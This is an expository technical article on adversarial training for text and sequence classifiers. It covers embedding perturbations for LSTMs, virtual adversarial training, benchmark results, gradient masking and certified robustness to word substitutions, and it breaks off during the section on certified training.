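# Adversarial training for sequential and discrete-input models: when it helps, when it hurts, and how to tune it

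## What adversarial training does and why discrete input complicates it

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model on inputs altered to raise its loss, the number that measures how wrong its output is. At each training step, a search procedure looks near an ordinary example for a version on which the current model does badly. The step then adjusts the model to do better on that version, usually alongside the original. The method developed in image classification, where an alteration is a slight change in the brightness of many pixels. The symbols in text, program traces and other sequences can't be changed slightly in this way, so adversarial training has to alter either the vectors that represent the symbols inside the model or the symbols themselves. The two approaches have different effects, and a good result with one is weak evidence about the other.

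### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made an image classifier misclassify a picture by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. The perturbed picture is an adversarial example. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition. For a natural input $x$, a distance measure $\mathcal{D}$ and a small number $\epsilon$, an adversarial example is any $x'$ with $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon$ that the model misclassifies. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses practically the same definition. It rests on the assumption that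 a change this small doesn't alter the true class, which is easy to accept for pixels but is a large part of the difficulty with words.

Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ on an input $x$ with correct label $y$ is small on average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside the average:

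$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$S$ is the perturbation set, the set of alterations the adversary may use. The inner maximisation holds the model fixed and searches for the alteration that gives the highest loss, which is the problem of attacking the model. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. If the inner maximum is small for an input, no alteration in $S$ can fool the model on that input, but this doesn't guarantee anything about alterations outside $S$.

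In practice nobody computes the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training lowers the loss at whatever alteration the search finds, usually by treating that alteration as a constant and taking an ordinary gradient step on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this step when the function is continuously differentiable and the maximiser is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They rely instead on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

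### One gradient step, or several

The cheapest way to attack the inner problem comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Close to $x$, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta,x,y) + g^\top \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

Only the term $g^\top\delta$ in the linearised loss depends on the perturbation. If no coordinate may move by more than a limit $\epsilon$, called the radius, the best choice is to move every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. This is the fast gradient sign method. If the radius instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the best choice points along the gradient, $\delta = \epsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, and raises the linearised loss by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. Miyato,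 Dai and Goodfellow (2016) used the Euclidean form when they brought the method to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*.

Changes this small do damage because they add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the sign perturbation shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, since its expected product with any fixed direction is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 89.4% of one-step adversarial examples at a radius of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Training with random noise of up to that size still left an error rate of at least 86.2%. Training a larger network on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial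 loss lowered the error rate to 17.9%. With the original network, this method also reduced test error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the small step and keeps the result within bounds:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

The search begins at a random point in the allowed region. Each of the $K$ inner steps computes the gradient at the current point, moves by a step of size $\alpha$, and applies the projection $\Pi$, which returns any point outside the region to the nearest allowed one. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on pixel values from 0 to 255. Each inner step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a training update at $K=7$ takes about eight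 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The extra steps matter most when the radius is large. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step examples at a large radius, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against PGD. At smaller radii, the loss was often close enough to linear that one step landed near the points PGD found. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that other gradient methods will not do much better than PGD, though it cannot exclude an isolated, much worse point that no gradient leads to.

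### Tokens, embeddings and recurrent networks

A text model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. In a malware detector, they may be bytes or the names of system calls. The model has a fixed vocabulary of $m$ tokens and formally represents token $k$ as a one-hot vector, which has $m$ entries, with a 1 in position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a matrix with one row per token selects row $k$, the token's embedding, which is typically a few hundred numbers that the model learns during training. The computation from there on is differentiable.

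The problem is entirely in the step before. Adding 0.01 to one entry of a one-hot vector produces a vector that represents no token. The vectors that do represent other tokens are all at a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2}$, so "good" is as far from "fine" as it is from "terrible". A radius below $\sqrt{2}$ therefore allows no replacement of a word, and a radius above it allows every one. The distance measure that makes the definition of an adversarial example work for images can't separate replacements that preserve meaning from those that change it.

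Miyato and colleagues trained recurrent networks as text classifiers. These networks process a sequence one token at a time. At position $t$, the network combines the embedding $v^{(t)}$ with the state $h^{(t-1)}$ from the previous position to produce a new state $h^{(t)}$. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell that lets the network retain or discard earlier information and keeps gradients from vanishing or exploding over long sequences. The classifier predicts from the last state or from the average of all states.

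The loop in this design looks like an obstacle to computing gradients, but it disappears once one writes the network out as a chain of $T$ copies of the same cell, one for each position. For a classifier that uses only the last state, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v^{(i)}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h^{(T)}} \cdot \frac{\partial h^{(T)}}{\partial h^{(T-1)}} \cdots \frac{\partial h^{(i+1)}}{\partial h^{(i)}} \cdot \frac{\partial h^{(i)}}{\partial v^{(i)}}$$

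where $h$ stands for everything the network carries forward, memory cell included. This is backpropagation through time. Its normal use is to find gradients for the weights, but the same backward pass also yields a gradient for the embedding at every position, and that gradient measures how the loss would respond if the token's vector moved a little.

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used these gradients for an early demonstration that recurrent networks can be fooled. They trained an LSTM on about 2,000 film reviews, with a 10,000-word dictionary and 128-dimensional embeddings. The attack goes through a review word by word. It finds the direction in which moving the word's embedding would make the current prediction less likely, then replaces the word with the dictionary word that lies most nearly in that direction.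 It stops when the prediction flips. The attack succeeded on every training review, with on average 9.18 replacements in a review of 71 words.

The 100% result is less alarming than it sounds. The attack targeted reviews from the training set, and the model was weak, with 78.21% accuracy on new reviews. The attack also didn't have to preserve grammar or meaning. One altered review reads "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", which is ungrammatical and which no human reader would take for praise. Still, the attack showed that gradients with respect to embeddings can guide an attack on real words. Only finitely many embeddings belong to actual words, a constraint that this attack and every later method have had to deal with.

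### Two remedies and a worked example

One approach is to add a perturbation vector to a token's embedding without requiring the result to match any real token. The gradient methods used for images then apply almost unchanged, with a few extra passes through the model. Unless training fixes the scale of the embeddings, a model can make a perturbation of any given radius negligible by lengthening its embedding vectors. The perturbed vector also usually corresponds to no token, so an attacker who can only type text cannot supply it. Miyato and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed their method purely as regularisation to help a classifier generalise better, without claiming that it defends against attacks.

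The alternative is to alter the input itself by replacing a word, changing a character or adding a token. Training on such discrete perturbations exposes the model to inputs that someone could actually send. But the gradient no longer leads directly to the worst case, so the inner maximisation becomes a search over combinations of changes, whose number multiplies with every position open to change. Someone also has to decide which changes preserve the label, because distance no longer determines this. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where, unlike in the image setting, the altered program may differ greatly from the original as long as it still does its harm.

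A classifier with two-dimensional embeddings can show how the remedies differ. Suppose it scores a one-word review by the dot product of the word's vector with $w = (2, 0)$, and the correct label is "positive". The logistic loss at score $s$ is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, so a lower score means a higher loss. The vocabulary has "good" at $(1.0, 0.2)$ and "fine" at $(0.6, 0.3)$. The loss rises fastest in the direction $-w$, so the worst perturbation of "good" with Euclidean length $\epsilon$ subtracts $\epsilon$ from the first coordinate. Because the score is linear, a single gradient step finds this perturbation exactly.

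| Input to the classifier | Vector | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good", unaltered | (1.0, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| "good" after an embedding perturbation of 0.3 | (0.7, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.220 |
| "fine" in place of "good" | (0.6, 0.3) | 1.2 | 0.263 |
| "good" after an embedding perturbation of 0.5 | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.313 |

With a radius of 0.5, the model trains on a point that corresponds to no word and is worse than "fine", the only replacement available for "good". "Fine" is about 0.41 away from "good", so it lies inside the region, and anything true of the whole region is also true of "fine". With a radius of 0.3, the search gets no further than a score of 1.4, so the model never trains on anything as bad as "fine". Because "fine" lies outside this smaller region, robustness throughout the region doesn't imply robustness to the replacement.

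A bigger radius is safer in this example's vocabulary, but in a real one, a region wide enough to hold every harmless synonym may also hold words that change the label. Training then pushes the model to give the same answer to inputs that need different ones. The gradient step is also less reliable in a deep network than in this example, because the worst point in the region may not lie in the direction of the first gradient.

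### What counts as success

Papers on adversarial training report improvements in at least three quantities that are easy to confuse. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Adversarial accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack, in the simplest case with the same kind of alteration used in training. A better attack can only lower this figure, so the measured value is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Transfer is robustness to a kind of perturbation that training left out. In the example, a model that withstands embedding perturbations of 0.3 has good adversarial accuracy against that kind of perturbation, and transfer concerns whether it also withstands "fine".

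Robustness to one type of perturbation often transfers poorly to others, even for images, where the types differ only in how their size is measured. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that training with a limit on the change to each pixel gives only limited robustness under other distance measures. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, list this as one of the two major limitations of adversarial training. Robustness to small changes in a vector is presumably even harder to transfer to word replacements, since the two kinds of change differ more.

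The other limitation on their list is lost clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training. After PGD training, it classified 87.3% correctly without an attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that on some problems, neither more data nor better optimisation can remove this loss. They constructed a problem in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each weakly correlated with it. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but an adversary can reverse the average by shifting each of them slightly. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem has an adversarial accuracy of at most 19%.

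The proof does not necessarily apply to text, because it requires a perturbation set large enough to overturn the weak features, and Tsipras and colleagues say the choice of set depends on the domain. Perturbations within a small region around a word's vector may leave every useful feature intact. In their experiments, adversarial training also raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but the gain shrank and then became a loss as the data grew. This exception may well apply to text, since labelled text is often scarce, and Miyato and colleagues did find higher clean accuracy on their text benchmarks. But a large set of allowed word replacements can remove the words on which the label depends, and clean accuracy will then probably fall.

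A model with high adversarial accuracy may also not be robust. In gradient masking, the model's gradients don't help find adversarial examples, so attacks that follow the gradient fail even though the examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six completely and one partially. They judged that PGD training does not rely on masking.

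They also listed warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attackers without access to the model do better than those with it, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses, a larger radius does not make attacks more successful, and an unlimited radius does not let them succeed every time. A defence can pass these checks and still owe its apparent robustness to masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed one that does in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

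The stronger test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of a specific defence in order to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one to be of very limited value. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive evaluations, and concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated. Discrete input adds another problem. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a word is a large change, so an attack that ranks replacements by gradient can miss a damaging word even when nothing masks the gradient. An attacker can instead try replacements one at a time, without gradients, and keep whichever lowers the probability of the correct label most.

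## LSTM text classifiers trained on perturbed word embeddings

Miyato and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had used adversarial training to improve a text classifier or a recurrent network. They perturbed the word embeddings rather than the words themselves and measured error on unaltered text. Adversarial training lowered that error on all five benchmarks. Later experiments mostly confirmed the gains, but regularisers that involve no adversary also produced a good part of them.

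### The classifier and the adversarial loss

The classifier is a one-layer LSTM with 1,024 units that processes text from left to right. A small hidden layer turns its final state into class probabilities. Following a 2015 method by Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, Miyato and colleagues first trained the LSTM as a language model, predicting the next word in both labelled and unlabelled texts. They then used the resulting embeddings and LSTM weights to initialise the classifier. The baseline also used dropout on the embeddings, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training. It therefore already had two strong aids to generalisation, pretraining and dropout, before adversarial training was added.

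To build the perturbation, one joins the embeddings of all $T$ words into a single long vector $s$ and takes one gradient step:

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)$$

The minus sign is there because $g$ points towards a higher probability of the correct label. The hat on $\theta$ means that this step treats the current parameters as constants. Since $\epsilon$ limits the length of the whole vector, the words share one budget, and those to which the prediction is most sensitive get the most of it. The adversarial loss is the average over the $N$ labelled texts of the usual loss at the perturbed point:

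$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid s_n + r_{\text{adv},n}; \theta)$$

Training minimises the sum of this loss and the ordinary loss. Miyato and colleagues tuned only $\epsilon$ and the dropout rate separately for each method.

Lengthening the embeddings, the loophole mentioned earlier, costs the model nothing. Multiply every embedding by 100 and divide the weights that read the embeddings by 100, and the network computes exactly the same function of the words, yet a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ now has a hundredth of its former effect. Miyato and colleagues closed the loophole by normalising the embeddings:

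$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

The mean and variance used to normalise the embeddings are computed separately for each coordinate over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its frequency in the training texts. Normalisation alone barely changed the baseline's error on IMDB, a standard set of film reviews, which was 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it.

It also gives the radius a meaning. A 256-dimensional vector whose coordinates have variance 1 is typically about 16 long. On IMDB a radius of 5 worked well, and if the search spread it evenly over an average review of 239 words, each word would move by about 0.3, or 2% of its length. (How the radius should change with text length is a matter for the section on settings.)

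It is less clear whether the loophole matters in practice. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov, 2019) left out normalisation because it lowered accuracy in the first experiments, and adversarial training still reduced test error.

### Virtual adversarial training

The adversarial loss needs a label, and most text has none. Virtual adversarial training puts the model's own current prediction in the label's place and penalises any change in it:

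$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid s; \hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid s + r; \theta)\,\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the second distribution departs from the first and is zero when they agree. The method chooses the perturbation $r$ of length at most $\epsilon$ that maximizes this divergence, so it smooths the classifier where its output is most sensitive. It works on both labelled and unlabelled text.

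A single gradient step from $r=0$ can't find this perturbation, because the divergence has its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, used the second-order approximation instead:

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $r=0$. Among vectors of a given length, this expression is largest along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. The power method finds that eigenvector by multiplying a random vector $d$ by $H$ and rescaling the product, again and again. For an average IMDB review $H$ has about 61,000 rows, far too many to compute, but the method needs only the product $Hd$, and the gradient at a point very close to zero supplies it:

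$$Hd \approx \frac{1}{\xi}\,\nabla_r D(r)\Big|_{r=\xi d}$$

With one multiplication, the recipe is to draw a tiny random vector, compute the gradient of the divergence at that point, and rescale the gradient to length $\epsilon$. Each update needs three backward passes, compared with one for ordinary training.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues were surprised that one multiplication by $H$ was enough on a range of image benchmarks. For a two-class classifier, this follows from the form of $H$. If $z$ is the log-odds of the first class and $p$ its probability, then $H = p(1-p)\,\nabla z\,\nabla z^\top$. The product $Hd$ lies along $\nabla z$ for almost any starting vector $d$, so the first multiplication already gives the exact eigenvector. The gradient in ordinary adversarial training also lies along $\nabla z$, so the two methods perturb the embeddings of a labelled film review along the same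 line. Adversarial training always moves them away from the correct label, while virtual adversarial training can move them either way, depending on the random start. On such tasks, the methods differ mainly in their training target and in whether they can use unlabelled text.

### Test errors and the noise control

Besides IMDB, Miyato and colleagues used Elec (Amazon reviews of electronics), RCV1 (Reuters news by topic), DBpedia (Wikipedia pages by category) and Rotten Tomatoes (snippets of film reviews). The table gives test error in per cent.

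| Training | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | DBpedia | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39 | 6.24 | 7.40 | 0.90 | 17.9 |
| Random noise, labelled texts | 7.20 | – | – | 0.85 | – |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled texts | 6.78 | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial | 6.21 | 5.61 | 7.12 | 0.79 | 16.8 |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91 | 5.54 | 7.05 | 0.76 | 19.1 |
| Both losses | 6.09 | 5.40 | 6.97 | – | 16.6 |

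On IMDB, virtual adversarial training cut the baseline's errors by a fifth, or about 370 of the 25,000 test reviews. This brought a one-directional LSTM level with the best earlier error rate, 5.94%, which had required a bidirectional network and extra pretrained features. On RCV1, the error rate fell by only about a third of a percentage point, and a bidirectional LSTM trained with the same loss lowered it further, to 6.71%. DBpedia has no unlabelled texts, so the improvement there can't come from extra data.

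The IMDB result held up over repeated runs. Park, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Dropout for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained each model five times in nearly the same set-up. The mean error was 7.16% for the baseline, 6.30% for adversarial training and 5.91% for virtual adversarial training, with standard deviations of about 0.1 percentage points or less.

Miyato and colleagues also trained models with Gaussian noise on each embedding in place of the computed perturbation, leaving the rest of the training unchanged. This comparison shows whether any disturbance of the embeddings would work as well. In a space of 61,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.004 with the gradient, so noise raises the linearised loss by less than a hundredth as much as an adversarial step of equal length. Every adversarial method beat every noise method on IMDB, but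 noise on labelled and unlabelled reviews still lowered the error by 0.61 points, about 40% of the gain from virtual adversarial training.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) wrote their own implementation for *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* and also got a little under half of the benefit from random noise. Noise reduced the error from 7.05% to 6.44%, and virtual adversarial training reduced it to 5.69%. Miyato and colleagues got roughly half of the benefit from random perturbations in their image experiments as well.

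The advantage of adversarial training over noise varies a lot with the task. Sato and colleagues also trained a bidirectional LSTM to mark grammatical errors word by word. Noise raised its score from 39.2 to 39.9, and adversarial training raised it to 42.3. By contrast, in *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification*, a course report on small datasets, Zhang and Yang (2018) found that Gaussian noise and adversarial training each added 0.3 points of accuracy on short film reviews. The comparison with the LSTM is rough, because they used a convolutional network and their perturbation rescaled the embeddings.

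### What happened to "good" and "bad"

A language model learns similar vectors for words that occur in similar contexts. "Good" and "bad" modify the same nouns, so they end up close together after pretraining, which is unhelpful for sentiment classification. In the baseline of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was still the third nearest neighbour of "good" after training on sentiment labels. It was sixth with random noise, 19th with adversarial training and 21st with virtual adversarial training. Among the neighbours of "bad", "good" fell from fourth to 36th. Miyato and colleagues attribute the shift to the training objective, which requires that a small movement of a vector not change the predicted sentiment, so words with opposite implications have to move apart.

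The explanation is plausible, but ordinary training can have a similar effect. Sachan and colleagues started from word vectors in which "bad" was the ninth nearest neighbour of "good". After training on the sentiment labels without an adversarial loss, "bad" was no longer among the ten nearest neighbours. When they added the adversarial losses, the neighbours became more specific to film reviews, with "well-acted" and "thought-provoking" among the closest. The separation of opposites is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training does something ordinary training does not.

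### Rotten Tomatoes and overfitting

On Rotten Tomatoes, virtual adversarial training alone raised the classifier's error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%. Using both losses together gave 16.6%. The dataset has 9,596 labelled training snippets with an average length of 20 words. Miyato and colleagues drew unlabelled text from 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, using only those shorter than 25 words.

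Miyato and colleagues suspect that because the labelled texts were so few and short, the loss on unlabelled text overwhelmed the supervised loss, and the model learned to make stable predictions at the expense of correct ones. In slides on the paper, they add that a model that misclassifies an unlabelled snippet would then learn to misclassify the inputs around it too. They report no experiment that tests this conjecture.

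Other results partly support this explanation. Sachan and colleagues varied the amount of unlabelled text they used alongside 25,000 labelled IMDB reviews. The benefit levelled off at about 25,000 unlabelled reviews and error rose sharply beyond that, so they recommended roughly equal amounts of each. On Rotten Tomatoes, the ratio of unlabelled to labelled text was about 800 to 1 before the length filter. But a high ratio can't be the full explanation, because RCV1 had more than 40 unlabelled articles for every labelled one and virtual adversarial training still helped there.

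The failure also didn't recur when Sato and colleagues ran the method on the same snippets, again with Amazon reviews as unlabelled text. Error was 17.4% for their baseline, 15.8% with adversarial training and 14.3% with virtual adversarial training. They stopped training when performance on held-out data stopped improving, which Miyato and colleagues had not done. Early stopping might have prevented the unlabelled loss from dominating training, though the batch sizes also differed. Chance may have contributed to the original result, since 1.2 points is only about 13 snippets in a test set of 1,066, although Miyato and colleagues averaged over five random splits.

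Adversarial training on labelled text can still overfit. On IMDB, its test loss fell below the baseline's but rose again late in training. Its loss on perturbed test reviews also rose, so the model had overfitted the adversarial objective too. Virtual adversarial training, which also used the 50,000 unlabelled reviews, kept both losses low. Sachan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Ordinary training began to overfit after five epochs and adversarial training after ten, while virtual adversarial training hardly overfitted.

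### How much other regularisers deliver

Dropout is a natural comparison because it also disturbs the network during training. Park and colleagues tested several forms of it on the LSTM's hidden units. Variational dropout switches off the same random units at every position in the text. Expectation-linear dropout penalises the difference between the outputs of the full network and a randomly thinned one, while fraternal dropout compares two randomly thinned networks and penalises the difference between their outputs.

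Adversarial dropout searches for the units whose removal changes the output most. Each unit is either on or off, so the search is discrete, like a search over words. The method treats each on/off setting as a number between 0 and 1, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of flipping it, and flips the most influential settings first, up to 4% of them on these text tasks. The version that recomputes the gradient halfway through works better.

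| Regulariser added to the baseline | IMDB error (%) | Elec error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.164 | 6.155 |
| Variational dropout | 7.042 | 6.114 |
| Expectation-linear dropout | 6.358 | 5.734 |
| Fraternal dropout | 6.349 | 5.785 |
| Adversarial training | 6.296 | 5.652 |
| Adversarial dropout | 6.005 | 5.603 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 5.914 | 5.610 |
| Adversarial dropout and virtual adversarial training | 5.687 | 5.621 |

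Expectation-linear and fraternal dropout, which use only random masks, achieved about 65% of the gain from virtual adversarial training on IMDB and around 70 to 75% on Elec. Most of the benefit in this set-up therefore came from training the model to make consistent predictions under some perturbation, and the rest came from choosing the worst perturbation. Adversarial perturbations of the embeddings and of the hidden units worked about equally well, and combining them helped on IMDB but not on Elec.

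Careful ordinary training also closes part of the gap. Sachan and colleagues trained a one-layer bidirectional LSTM on IMDB without language-model pretraining. They learned word vectors with word2vec, a simpler method based on which words occur near each other, and then fine-tuned the vectors along with the classifier. They kept a vocabulary of 80,000 words and ran backpropagation through the full length of each review. With the ordinary loss alone, the error was 6.43%, nearly a point below the baseline of Miyato and colleagues and close to their result for adversarial training. Cutting the vocabulary to 30,000 words raised the error to 7.78%. The success was partly specific to IMDB, since the same recipe had an error of 7.40% on Elec, well above the pretrained baseline's 6.24%.

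Sachan and colleagues then added the adversarial loss, the virtual adversarial loss and entropy minimisation, which rewards confident predictions and needs no labels. The next table gives the resulting IMDB errors in per cent.

| Added to the ordinary loss | Labelled reviews only | With unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.43 | – |
| Adversarial | 5.96 | – |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.98 | 5.52 |
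| Entropy minimisation | 6.46 | 5.78 |
| Virtual adversarial and entropy minimisation | – | 4.47 |
| All three | 5.68 | 4.32 |

Adversarial training still improved this stronger model by about half a point, but by only 0.15 points once the other two terms were in place. Combining virtual adversarial training with entropy minimisation gave the largest improvement, which was more than the sum of their separate effects. The results with unlabelled reviews are probably somewhat optimistic, because the unlabelled set included the test reviews. Training with the full mixture took roughly 15 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 15 minutes for the ordinary loss.

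### Why this is not a defence

All of these gains were measured on unaltered text, and Miyato and colleagues claimed nothing more. Distances between the word embeddings suggest that the training offers little protection against altered text. On IMDB after adversarial training, the nearest neighbour of "great" was at a cosine distance of about 0.16. If both vectors have the typical length of 16, they are about 9 apart, so even a perturbation that applied the full radius of 5 to one word would not reach another word.

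The directions don't correspond to sensible replacements either. When Sato and colleagues looked for the word that best matched one such perturbation, it pointed from "practise" towards the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY". They then restricted the perturbations to directions that lead towards the ten nearest words. The IMDB error was practically unchanged, at 6.08% compared with 6.12% without the restriction, but the perturbations became readable and exposed weaknesses in the trained models. In one review, replacing "this" with "that" changed a trained model's prediction from negative to positive.

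Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, measured the protection by attacking IMDB classifiers with two algorithms that search for damaging combinations of synonyms. An ordinarily trained bidirectional LSTM kept an accuracy of 1.0% under one attack and 0.2% under the other. Training with Miyato and colleagues' method raised these figures to 20.1% and 11.7%. A convolutional network gained more, reaching 36.7% and 46.2%. Some robustness therefore transfers from embedding perturbations to replaced words, but the LSTM still misclassified most reviews. With training methods that accounted for the allowed synonyms when constructing the perturbation, the same LSTM architecture kept between 60% and 79% accuracy.

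## Provable robustness to word substitutions

A classifier that resists one attack may still fail against a better one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained text classifiers whose answers they could prove correct on most test inputs, whichever listed synonyms an attacker chose. Training this way lowered clean accuracy by several points, and the method has not carried over to large models.

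### Too many variants to train on

For a text $x$, let $S(x,i)$ be the list of words allowed at position $i$, including the original word. The attacker may use any text in the set

$$B(x) = \{\tilde x : \tilde x_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

Ten words with three options each give 59,049 possible texts. The median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ variants, and the review with the most has $10^{271}$.

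Jia and colleagues adapted their substitution lists from a 2018 attack by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues. Each word's list contains up to eight of its nearest neighbours within a distance limit, in a vector space that keeps antonyms far apart. During testing, but not training, a language model also removes replacements that make the passage much less likely.

Data augmentation adds randomly chosen variants of each text to the training data, four per text in the main experiments. Even 64, the largest number tested, is a negligible share of $10^{31}$ possible variants, and a random variant is rarely the worst one.

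A simpler idea is to give all neighbouring words the same embedding, so that swapping them does not change the model's output. But because neighbours have other neighbours, this would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, avoid this by assigning shared codes greedily, starting with the most frequent words. Some neighbours then get different codes, so the encoding does not guarantee robustness to every listed replacement.

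### From word vectors to a bound on the loss

Interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues took from computer vision, replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. It starts by drawing a box around the vectors of the allowed words. If $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the vector for word $w$, the limits at position $i$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

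In the earlier two-dimensional example, "good" was at (1.0, 0.2) and "fine" at (0.6, 0.3). Their box runs from 0.6 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.3 in the second. It contains both words, but also points such as (0.6, 0.2) that belong to neither.

A linear layer computes $a^\top v + b$. The result is largest when positive weights meet upper limits and negative weights meet lower limits. In terms of the centre and half-width of the box, the output lies in $[\mu - r, \mu + r]$, where

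$$\mu = a^\top \frac{\ell + u}{2} + b, \qquad r = |a|^\top \frac{u - \ell}{2}$$

With weights $a = (2, 4)$ and $b = 0$, the centre gives $\mu = 2.6$ and the half-widths give $r = 0.6$, so the score lies between 2.0 and 3.2. The actual scores are 2.8 for "good" and 2.4 for "fine". To bound the output of a function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid or tanh in an LSTM, one applies the function to the lower and upper limits separately.

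An LSTM also multiplies pairs of uncertain numbers, because its gates scale what enters and leaves the memory cell. The extremes of a product always occur at extremes of the two factors, so four multiplications are enough. Suppose "good" sets a gate to 0.2 and proposes 0.8 for the memory cell, while "fine" sets the gate to 0.9 and proposes −0.5. The gate then lies in [0.2, 0.9] and the proposal in [−0.5, 0.8], and the four products are:

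| | Proposal −0.5 | Proposal 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Gate 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.72 |

The resulting interval, [−0.45, 0.72], is correct but too wide. "Good" produces 0.16 and "fine" produces −0.45, while the upper bound of 0.72 combines the gate value of one word with the proposal of the other.

The limits on the network's final score also limit the loss. If the correct label is "positive" and the score lies between 2.0 and 3.2, the logistic loss is at most $\log(1+e^{-2.0})$, or 0.127. The actual worst replacement, "fine", gives a loss of 0.087. Since the lower limit on the score is positive, no allowed replacement can change the answer, and the input is certified. If the interval had extended below zero, the calculation would not have shown whether a replacement could change the answer.

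Interval bounds overestimate the inner maximum of the min-max objective, whereas gradient search underestimates it.

### Training on the bound

Certified training minimises a mixture of the normal loss $L$ and the upper bound $u$ on the worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} (1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y) + \kappa\,u(\theta,x,y)$$

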